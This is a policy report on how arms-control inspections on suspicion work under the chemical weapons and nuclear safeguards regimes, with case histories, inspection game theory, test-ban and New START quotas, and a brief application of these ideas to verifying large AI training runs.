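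Syria is the strongest evidence against the deterrent view. Assad's government hid part of its programme for 11 years while any member could have requested an inspection. The case is unusual because the government was fighting for its survival, had Russia's protection, and had joined the Convention only after the Ghouta attack. The threat of inspection failed to deter a desperate government, but that is little evidence about whether it has deterred governments at peace. A government that considered a small programme and decided against it would leave nothing for inspectors or journalists to find.

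Sudan could provide a better test. If it accepts the OPCW's help and opens the two reported sites, supporters of the deterrent view can cite it as an example of voluntary cooperation, though a weak one, because sanctions and bad publicity could have had the same effect. More useful evidence would come from comparing how accused governments behave when a rival openly considers a challenge inspection with how they behave when it threatens only sanctions. So far there are too few cases to do this well.

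A first real request would also help show whether the unused power had lost its force, whatever inspectors found. If it had, some other members might respond by correcting their declarations or inviting inspectors to sites they had not disclosed. If other members did nothing, they might have little to hide, or they might still not feel threatened.

The most direct evidence would be what officials in a cheating government told each other at the time. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. If the papers show that Assad's officials moved weapons or limited production because they expected a challenge inspection, the power to request one had some effect even on them. If they planned for air strikes and routine visits but never mentioned Article IX, it probably had none. By March OPCW experts had scanned the documents and were still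 analysing them.

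## How the IAEA inspects on suspicion

The IAEA can itself call an inspection on suspicion, so no government has to accuse another to start one. The agency has had this power since the early 1970s but made little use of it until after the 1991 Gulf War, when it learned how much Iraq had hidden.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. It declared a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which held highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel. Inspectors visited about twice a year to check the fuel. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they again found all of it in place.

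They were right about the fuel, but Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme since the early 1980s. Some of the work went on in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which routine inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq was also enriching uranium at an undeclared plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, using large electromagnets to separate the uranium-235. The United States had developed this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful. After the invasion, Iraqi officials also planned to make a single bomb from the inspected fuel between two inspections, but the war interrupted them.

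The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and governments passed it intelligence on where to look. That June, as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, inspectors photographed lorries carrying parts of the electromagnets away from a military site near Fallujah. Within months the agency had uncovered most of the programme. A state that hadn't just lost a war would be unlikely to accept such powers, so the agency looked again at what its ordinary agreements already allowed.

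### Special inspections

The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including any the state fails to declare. In principle, then, the agency already had a duty to look for hidden material in Iraq. Its routine inspectors could visit only agreed points at declared plants, but paragraph 73 also allows special inspections. The agency can make one to check a state's special report, for example of a possible loss of material. It can also make one if it considers the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, "not adequate" for it to do its job.

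Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency may then get access to extra places or information "in agreement with the State". The text gives no deadline in hours. If the state disagrees, it can take the question to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors or to arbitration, which could take months. To prevent stalling, paragraph 18 lets the Board demand any action it finds "essential and urgent" without waiting for the dispute to end.

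A special inspection needs the state's consent, but a state that refuses may have to defy the IAEA's Board of Governors. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material.

### Romania and North Korea

Romania was the easy case because its new leaders had no reason to protect their predecessors' secret. The communist government fell in December 1989, and in 1992 the new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed that a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. A bomb needs tens of thousands of times as much. The Board reported the finding to the Security Council for information only, and nobody proposed a penalty.

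North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said its scientists had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and wiped surfaces for traces.

These samples could be dated from the way plutonium decays. Reactor plutonium includes a form called plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium-241, in about 14.3 years. Separating the plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After t years:

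americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples analysed in 1992 should all have given about 0.10. Instead, the results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The traces of plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown to inspectors. North Korea had evidently separated more than it declared, but inspectors couldn't tell from the analysis whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

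Nuclear waste from the earlier operations would have helped to settle that. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. The Board studied the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, and in May the Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions.

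North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal put off the question of North Korea's earlier plutonium until the reactors were well advanced. It collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon. The agency never inspected the two waste sites. Its inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. They have not been back since, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, and the agency now relies mainly on satellite images.

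The inspectors had exposed a false declaration within months, using only a few samples. The request for a special inspection then made the dispute public but did not gain them access.

### Syria's bombed reactor

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Seven months later, the United States said the building had been a nearly complete nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria allowed the IAEA to visit once, in June 2008, after clearing the ruins and putting up a new building. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria refused to let inspectors return or visit three other sites that might have been connected.

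The agency could have called a special inspection in Syria but never did. Syria would probably have refused, and a second refusal after North Korea's would have made the agency's power to call such inspections look even weaker. The Board was also divided. Since the reactor no longer existed, an inspection could have clarified what had happened but was not urgently needed to stop anything.

The agency also didn't need a special inspection to take the case to the Board. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspectors took samples at the three other sites in 2024. In September 2025, 18 years after the bombing, the agency reported that it had found uranium particles at one of them.

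### The Additional Protocol

By the mid-1990s, a special inspection had come to look like a public accusation. The IAEA wanted a less dramatic way to visit places outside its routine inspections, so in May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought one into force. Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are among those that have not.

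Under the protocol, a state must declare much more than its nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report its uranium mines, its nuclear research (including work that uses no nuclear material), and the factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must also report exports of such equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. The agency can compare these reports with one another, so a government that hides a centrifuge plant must also hide the workshops that supply it or invent another customer for the parts.

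The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which is short-notice access to places beyond those where they routinely inspect nuclear material. The grounds depend on the place:

- On a declared nuclear site or at a uranium mine, inspectors may go to any building to check that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. They don't need a specific suspicion.
- At other declared places, such as a centrifuge workshop, the agency needs a question about whether the state's reports are correct and complete, or an inconsistency in them. A workshop might, for instance, have bought more high-strength steel than its reported output would use.
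- Anywhere else in the country, the agency may ask to take environmental samples at a particular spot. If the results don't answer its question, inspectors may look around and measure radiation there.

If the agency has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must give the state a chance to explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The protocol also bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", which stops complementary access from becoming a second programme of routine inspections.

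The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice in most cases. The notice period falls to two hours when inspectors already at a nuclear site for another inspection or a design check want to see a different building there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2021). That is enough time to lock up documents but not to remove a row of centrifuges.

Inspectors usually take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth. A laboratory then looks for uranium or plutonium particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures the composition of each particle separately.

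Uranium particles are hard to clean away. In 2003 Iran heavily renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take swabs, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA later judged this mostly plausible. The swabs proved that Iran had hidden centrifuge work at the site, but not that it had enriched the uranium found there.

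### How these powers compare with a challenge inspection

| | Chemical challenge inspection | IAEA special inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Another member state | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| Grounds | A suspected breach of the treaty | A state's special report, or inadequate information | None needed on a nuclear site; usually a question or inconsistency elsewhere |
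| Where | Any place in the country | Any extra place agreed with the state | Declared places; environmental samples elsewhere |
| Speed | 12 hours' notice before the team lands, then up to 108 hours before it enters the site | No fixed time; the two sides must consult first | 24 hours' notice, or two at a site where inspectors are already working |
| Who can object | 31 of 41 Council members can block it | The state; the Board can overrule it | No blocking vote; the state may offer a nearby place if it can't give access to an undeclared one |
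| Limit on number | None | None | None, but the visits may not be systematic |
| Use by December 2026 | None known | Rare; Romania accepted one in 1992 and North Korea refused one in 1993 | Typically more than a hundred times a year |

Complementary access under the Additional Protocol is much faster, but narrower. At an undeclared laboratory, nuclear inspectors start by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material, while chemical inspectors can ask for records, interviews and a look inside. Surface sampling suits nuclear inspectors better than it would a chemical team, because uranium and plutonium last far longer than most chemical agents and seldom turn up in processed form by accident.

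The contrast in the last row partly reflects who has to make the request. Canada has no reason to take offence when an international official asks to see a storeroom as part of the job, whereas a government that asks is accusing another by name. But most complementary access takes place at declared sites in cooperative countries, where little is at stake. When the IAEA had strong evidence against Syria, successive Directors General were as reluctant to call a special inspection as governments have been to request a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. Letting the inspectorate start inspections makes ordinary checks easier, but confronting a state that is likely to refuse is still politically difficult.

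### Iran's undeclared locations

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2016 to 2021 under its 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). In January 2020 the agency used the protocol to request access to two undeclared sites, at Varamin and Marivan. Part of the evidence came from an archive of Iranian documents that Israel had stolen in 2018. Iran refused, arguing that it did not have to answer questions based on material from a hostile intelligence service. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and inspectors took their samples in August and September. Access took about seven months instead of the 24 hours in the protocol.

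The samples from both places contained uranium particles. In 2023 the agency accepted that Iran had given a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan, but Iran never credibly explained those at Varamin. In May 2025 the agency concluded that the two places and a third, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Delay had held the agency up for years but had not destroyed the physical evidence.

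### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. In late June, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, saying the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not hit. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency then carried out no inspections until it visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June.

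Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium is the most urgent concern. The agency puts it at 440.9 kg, enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. In significant quantities, each containing 25 kg of uranium-235, this comes to:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 = about 10.6

The agency aims to check such material every month, but it hasn't verified this stock since June 2025. In June 2026 it told its Board that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). If Iran handed over some uranium, inspectors would still have to work out where it had been and whether any was missing.

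IAEA inspectors also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. They were due to make their first visit on the day the strikes began, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told the Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. In mid-November he said inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according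 to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Iran replies that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to attack the same sites. It told Board members that there was no guarantee against inspectors' findings being used to guide further strikes, since the United States sits on the Board and would see them. This fear has some basis in the rules. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency must keep what it learns confidential but may give the Board specific information where necessary. A full report on where the uranium is stored would help anyone choosing targets.

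The same agreement makes a complete refusal harder to justify. Under paragraph 76, a state that decides unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access must promptly work out arrangements with the agency so that inspectors can still do their job. Iran could, for instance, move the uranium to one protected place and let inspectors measure it there. The agency has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". Iran says discussions cannot proceed until the threats end, but that it remains committed to resuming inspections.

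Inspectors may never recover everything they knew before the war. Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but it also breaks seals, disables cameras, and gives the state a reason or an excuse to keep inspectors out. Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor also made inspection harder, because inspectors arrived to find the site cleared.

### Saudi Arabia's agreement without the protocol

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that would allow the Saudis to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, either of which could supply material for a weapon. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates gave up both in its 2009 agreement with the United States (Al-Monitor, 2026). The United States did not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. The Saudi crown prince has said that his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

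In place of the protocol, a separate safeguards text gives the IAEA short-notice access to any place on a "covered site", meaning a site used for activities under the agreement. As under the protocol, the notice period is 24 hours in general and two hours when inspectors are already on site. Enrichment and reprocessing may take place only on covered sites. But inspectors get no new right to visit undeclared sites, which is the main objection of the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

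Grossi called the result "very satisfactory" but said that the protocol gives more access. Reuters noted that he was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least not to oppose him. He has a point about declared plants, where the Saudi terms are stronger than those of an ordinary safeguards agreement. If Iraq had accepted similar terms for Tuwaitha in the 1980s, inspectors could have entered the other buildings there at two hours' notice, but they would have had no right to visit Tarmiya.

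The IAEA could still ask for a special inspection elsewhere in Saudi Arabia, as it did in North Korea. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published on 3 December 2026, the agreement was expected to take effect later that month.

### When a state refuses

The IAEA cannot force its way in. If consultation fails, the Director General reports to the Board, which can demand access. If the state still refuses, the Board can rely on paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, which requires it to find only that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to weapons, not to prove that any has. A state therefore can't escape censure just by hiding the evidence, though the Board must first give it every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

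The Board can then cut off the agency's technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where all the agency's members meet, suspend the state's membership privileges. It can also report the state to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto binding sanctions. Both voted against reporting Iran in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act.

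The Council was more united after the Board reported Iran in 2006. It ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions, but Iran did not comply with most of the demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Inspectors gained wider access only with the 2015 deal, which offered relief from those sanctions. The pressure probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but the deal took nine years to reach, and Iran kept building centrifuges in the meantime.

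Iran had less to lose from a new report in 2026 because the UN had already restored sanctions in 2025, and the United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear plants. In September its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

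## How routine inspection and inspection on suspicion work together

In North Korea, samples taken during an ordinary check of the country's first declaration gave the IAEA grounds to request a special inspection. Routine inspections and inspections on suspicion also depend on each other in less dramatic ways.

### What each contributes

Inspectors learn from routine inspections what normal activity looks like, so they can notice a sudden change such as extra lorries leaving a plant each week. Routine inspections also keep inspectors trained, which matters if an urgent inspection is needed only once in a generation.

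The most important effect of routine inspection is to stop states from using declared sites to cheat. A declared plant already has the equipment, skilled staff and deliveries that raise no suspicion, so without inspectors it would be the easiest place to break the treaty. If inspectors visit it, a state that wants to cheat has to build a second plant, supply it secretly and keep its workers quiet. Each of those steps gives a satellite operator, a customs officer or a defector another chance to notice.

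Inspection on suspicion is for hidden plants, like those Iraq concealed from its routine inspectors. The threat of such an inspection also gives a government a reason to declare a doubtful site, which routine inspectors can then visit.

The nuclear record fits this account. Baker found that the older IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but knew of no major failure as of 2023 where the Additional Protocol also applied. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations and nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed.

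### How much detection deters

Suppose that a state gains g if it cheats and nobody catches it, and loses c if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, cheating doesn't pay when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

p × c > (1 − p) × g

Rearranging gives the chance of detection needed to deter:

p > g ÷ (g + c)

If the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one, deterrence requires a chance of detection above 50%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, anything above 10% is enough. Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold for arms control treaties in *Applications of Inspection Games*.

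A cheat at an undeclared site is caught only if a signal appears, someone calls an inspection because of it, and the inspectors find evidence. The chance of detection is the product of the chances of these three events. The last column below shows how many times larger the penalty must be than the gain from cheating in order to deter it.

| Signal appears | Someone calls an inspection | Inspectors find evidence | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
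|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% | 2.3 times the gain |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 5.7 times |
| 60% | 2% | 50% | 0.6% | 166 times |
| 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% | 49 times |

The last row assumes that satellites miss nothing and inspectors never fail, yet the chance of detection is only 2% because governments hardly ever ask for an inspection. Better sensors and laboratories can't make up for that. Since no state is known to have requested a chemical challenge inspection, a would-be cheat could reasonably put the middle figure, the chance of a request, close to zero.

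A cheat will also compare the chance of detection at different sites. If it is 90% at a declared plant and 15% at a secret one, the cheat will prefer the secret plant, and raising the 90% to 95% would not deter it. Cutting the 90% to 5%, however, would let the cheat use the declared plant and save the cost of building another.

The model leaves out some things that deter governments, such as sanctions. Other states can impose these based on the signal alone, as the United States did with Sudan, so a cheat may be punished without any inspection. The model also assumes that a cheat weighs the chance of being caught. The cheat acts on its own estimate of that chance, which may be wrong.

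### Why most alarms are false

The obvious way to raise the middle figure is to call inspections on weaker evidence, but this means accusing more innocent states. Suppose that intelligence agencies watch 10,000 suspect sites, of which 1% are guilty. Their methods raise an alarm at 80% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones:

- 100 guilty sites produce 80 alarms.
- 9,900 innocent sites produce 495 alarms.

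Of the 575 alarms, 80 are real, or about 14%. A government that requested an inspection after every alarm would be wrong about six times for each time it was right. Each mistake would use up goodwill, invite retaliation and make the next request less believable. Waiting for stronger evidence is therefore sensible for any one government, although waiting weakens deterrence for everyone.

Routine inspectors can resolve many alarms more easily. If the odd purchase or the new pipe is at a declared plant, they can look into it on their next visit, and nobody is embarrassed if the explanation is innocent. Their knowledge of normal operations can also prevent false alarms. If it cut the false-alarm rate at innocent sites from 5% to 1%, the number of false alarms would fall from 495 to 99, and 45% of all alarms would be real.

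Requiring a second, independent source with the same error rates to agree would raise the share even more, to 72%, but 36 of the 100 guilty sites would then escape instead of 20. The two sources also may not be independent, since both could rely on the same informant.

### When the inspector also chooses

In practice, the inspector's behaviour and the state's depend on each other, so inspection game theory studies them together. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work in this field in the early 1960s.

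One of the main results concerns false alarms that cost both sides something. If the state always complied, inspections would produce nothing except false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop. The state would then do better to cheat. The game settles only when each side acts at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing course. Avenhaus solves for the state's odds:

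chance of cheating = 1 ÷ (1 + (v ÷ e) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate))

Here v is the inspector's gain from catching a violation instead of missing it, and e is the inspector's loss from a false alarm. With the 80% and 5% rates above, the state cheats 6% of the time if v and e are equal. If e is ten times v, the state cheats 38% of the time, because the inspector then benefits from inspecting only when cheating is common.

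If an inspector announces a policy in advance and is sure to carry it out, the state's best response is to comply, even though false alarms still happen. Theorists call this inspector leadership. A treaty that requires a computer to select plants at random for inspection every year comes close to it. Challenge inspections lack this advance commitment, because a government decides each time whether to take on the burden of requesting one.

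The commitment has to hold even when it deters violations and inspectors therefore find none. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors. Avenhaus points out that if the inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay their fares and there would be no fines to collect. An arms inspectorate that finds nothing has the same difficulty justifying its budget.

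Arms control officials often object that these models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts can show that compliance is a state's best choice only by working out what would happen if it did not comply. A stronger objection is that the results depend on gains and penalties that no government publishes and that two analysts would estimate differently. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting whether a change will make cheating more or less likely than for calculating exact percentages.

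### What happens when inspections run out

Many treaties limit the number of inspections in a year. In 1962, Melvin Dresher analysed the case where an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the state can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the analysis to states that cheat more than once.

If an inspector has one inspection to use in three months, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, the inspector should choose the first month with probability 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. The last month needs the most weight because a cheat can wait to see whether the inspection has already been used. If the inspector commits to these odds, the state complies while the inspection is still available and cheats once it has gone. The state therefore cheats half the time, when the inspection falls in the first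 or second month.

The model assumes that an inspection always exposes a violation committed in the same month, and that the game ends when the inspector catches the state. Both assumptions favour the inspector, so real quotas probably work less well than in the model.

### Three inspections or seven

Quotas mattered most in the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unidentified events. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy.

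The American negotiator Arthur Dean started from a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 events a year and American scientists estimated more, so the ratio gave a demand for 12 to 20 inspections (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). In late 1962 Dean lowered this to between eight and ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, apparently believing that Dean had already agreed to roughly that number. Dean denied it, and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, called it a misunderstanding.

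By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections. A Soviet negotiator had already argued that earlier cuts proved the American numbers had no foundation, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The argument had some merit, though the Soviet number had no better foundation.

Dean told the Soviet side that a quota of two or three inspections "would really only be one", because the United States could never let itself run out, and after the first there would be a great debate about whether it could use the others. Von Stengel's formula supports the first part of this argument. With 12 monthly periods and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, a quota of three runs out before the end of the year 55% of the time, and a quota of seven only 10% of the time. If the penalty is nine times the gain,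 the inspector can inspect less often, and a quota of three runs out only 7% of the time. The right quota therefore depends partly on the penalty for a state that is caught.

The chance of inspecting a secret test also depends on the number of unidentified events. If one secret test is hidden among 60 events and inspectors choose at random, three inspections give a 5% chance of visiting it and seven give 12%. Among 12 events, the chances are 25% and 58%. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that by August 1962 American research suggested the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 15 larger unidentified events a year.

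Earlier estimates had been far worse. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero. Much of the dispute over inspections was therefore about false alarms that better seismology would have removed. American negotiators couldn't have been sure of that in 1963, because seismologists had also made the opposite error. They had placed a 1961 American test about 130 km underground, a depth at which they would have classed it as an earthquake.

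In March the American delegate Charles Stelle proposed terms for the inspections, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963). Each inspection would cover an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometres, with a team of perhaps 20 to 28 people, including 14 experts from the accusing side. If the host excluded a sensitive defence site, the accuser could cancel without losing one of its seven inspections. Stelle argued that, with a smaller quota, each inspection had to deter as much as possible.

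In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of an inspection quota covering several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). Press reports put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years. With a pooled quota, the West could have used several inspections in a suspicious year, but it would have faced a longer period without any if it used them up early.

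The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. Even if they had, a complete ban might have failed, because it probably lacked the votes in the US Senate. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### New START's 18 a year

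New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side to carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for sites with only non-deployed equipment, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes this as a way to deter either side from loading more warheads than it declared.

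New START allowed fewer inspections than the 28 a year under START I, which worried some observers, but it also covered half as many sites: 35, all in Russia, compared with 70 across four former Soviet countries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that each of New START's ten base inspections covered work that used to take two. Counting those ten twice makes the new quota equivalent to 28, so the rate per site doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 a year.

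Inspecting ten missiles a year works well against large-scale cheating, even though the sample is small. If Russia had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, inspectors would have had about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them in a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an 88% chance over two years. If it had overloaded only one missile out of 400, the chance would have been 2.5% a year.

In New START's first year, each side used all 18 of its inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* reports that the two sides had carried out 294 by early 2019, about as many as the quotas allowed. No country has used a chemical challenge inspection, for which there is no quota. New START inspections were probably used more because they needed no evidence and accused nobody, so there was no debate of the kind Dean feared over whether to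 use the next one. But the quota couldn't keep inspections going when relations broke down, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing them.

### How much certainty is enough

A 2.5% chance of finding one overloaded missile can be acceptable, because one missile would hardly change the balance between two countries with hundreds each. American officials based a standard called effective verification on this idea. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the Senate its best-known version in 1988. He said verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

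The standard depends on how large a violation would have to be to matter and how long it would take to become dangerous. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models the second factor in an inspection game as a "critical time", the longest that cheating can go undetected without defeating the purpose of the agreement. The IAEA's goal of detecting diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month is a practical example.

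Critics have objected that small violations can matter. In 1962 a panel that Nitze led estimated that the proposed test-ban network might miss explosions below 1.5 to 3 kilotons in volcanic rock, and below 10 to 20 kilotons in loose sediment. Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below that limit. A state that gets away with minor breaches may also go on to larger ones. The standard suits chemical weapons poorly, since a few grams of nerve agent have no military significance but can kill a dissident.

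Another objection is that "significant" has no technical definition, so a treaty's supporters can set a lower standard and its opponents a higher one. Richards and Zavales call the acceptability of a given monitoring capability "ultimately a political question". In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) also interprets the 1963 figures of three and seven inspections as judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

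Opponents of a test ban raised the standard for verification by imagining very capable cheats. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The physics was sound, though later experiments pointed to a smaller reduction. The United States tried to prepare such a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, but by 1965 it had spent more than $3.2 million without starting construction. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns researchers on AI verification against this sort of worst-case thinking. The warning is fair, because refusing an imperfect treaty has drawbacks too. Some small Soviet tests might have escaped detection under a complete ban in 1963, but the ban would have outlawed the hundreds of larger tests that both sides went on to carry out.

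The American strategist Fred Iklé made a different criticism in 1961, when he asked what would follow detection. Timely warning is of little use to governments that can't agree on a response, as the Security Council's handling of Syria and North Korea later showed. For AI, Daley imagines an American–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs, and suggests that the two sides settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. The time available to stop a secret run would depend on the hardware. Inspectors could discover a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in its sixth month and still stop it if it used 10,000 H100s, but with 100,000 it would finish within a month.

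## How inspected sites protect their secrets

Inspectors who reach a suspected site in time must still agree with the host on what they may see. A base suspected of storing nerve agent may also hold missile parts, and a chemical company may use a process that its competitors would pay to learn. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through its rules on managed access. The United States dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place. The Heritage Foundation, arguing against ratification in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, called this a unilateral concession but said it helped speed up the negotiations.

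### What a chemical site may hide

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives examples of how a host may protect secrets during a challenge inspection. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers and other electronics. They may also log off computers and turn off instruments that display data, so that an inspector walking through a control room doesn't learn the temperature and pressure of a secret process. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

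The host may restrict sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. This limit could stop inspectors from finding an unscheduled chemical such as epibatidine, but it also protects secrets, because a test that identified every compound in a drop of waste would reveal a company's recipe along with any sarin.

If a site has many sensitive rooms, the host may ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of them, and the inspectors choose which. Suppose a base has 40 rooms and the two sides agree on ten. If one room hides a weapons laboratory, the inspectors have a 25% chance of entering it. If three rooms do, the chance of entering at least one is 59%. The host keeps most of its rooms private but can't steer the inspectors away from any particular one.

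The host must still try to resolve the doubt another way, for instance by lifting one corner of a cover to show that the machine underneath is a lathe. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method, collect only facts that bear on the suspicion, and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant.

The weakness is that the host decides whether to remove the cover. A state that is complying with the treaty but protecting a secret aircraft could behave in the same way as one hiding a nerve agent, and the inspectors could do little more than record how much they were allowed to see.

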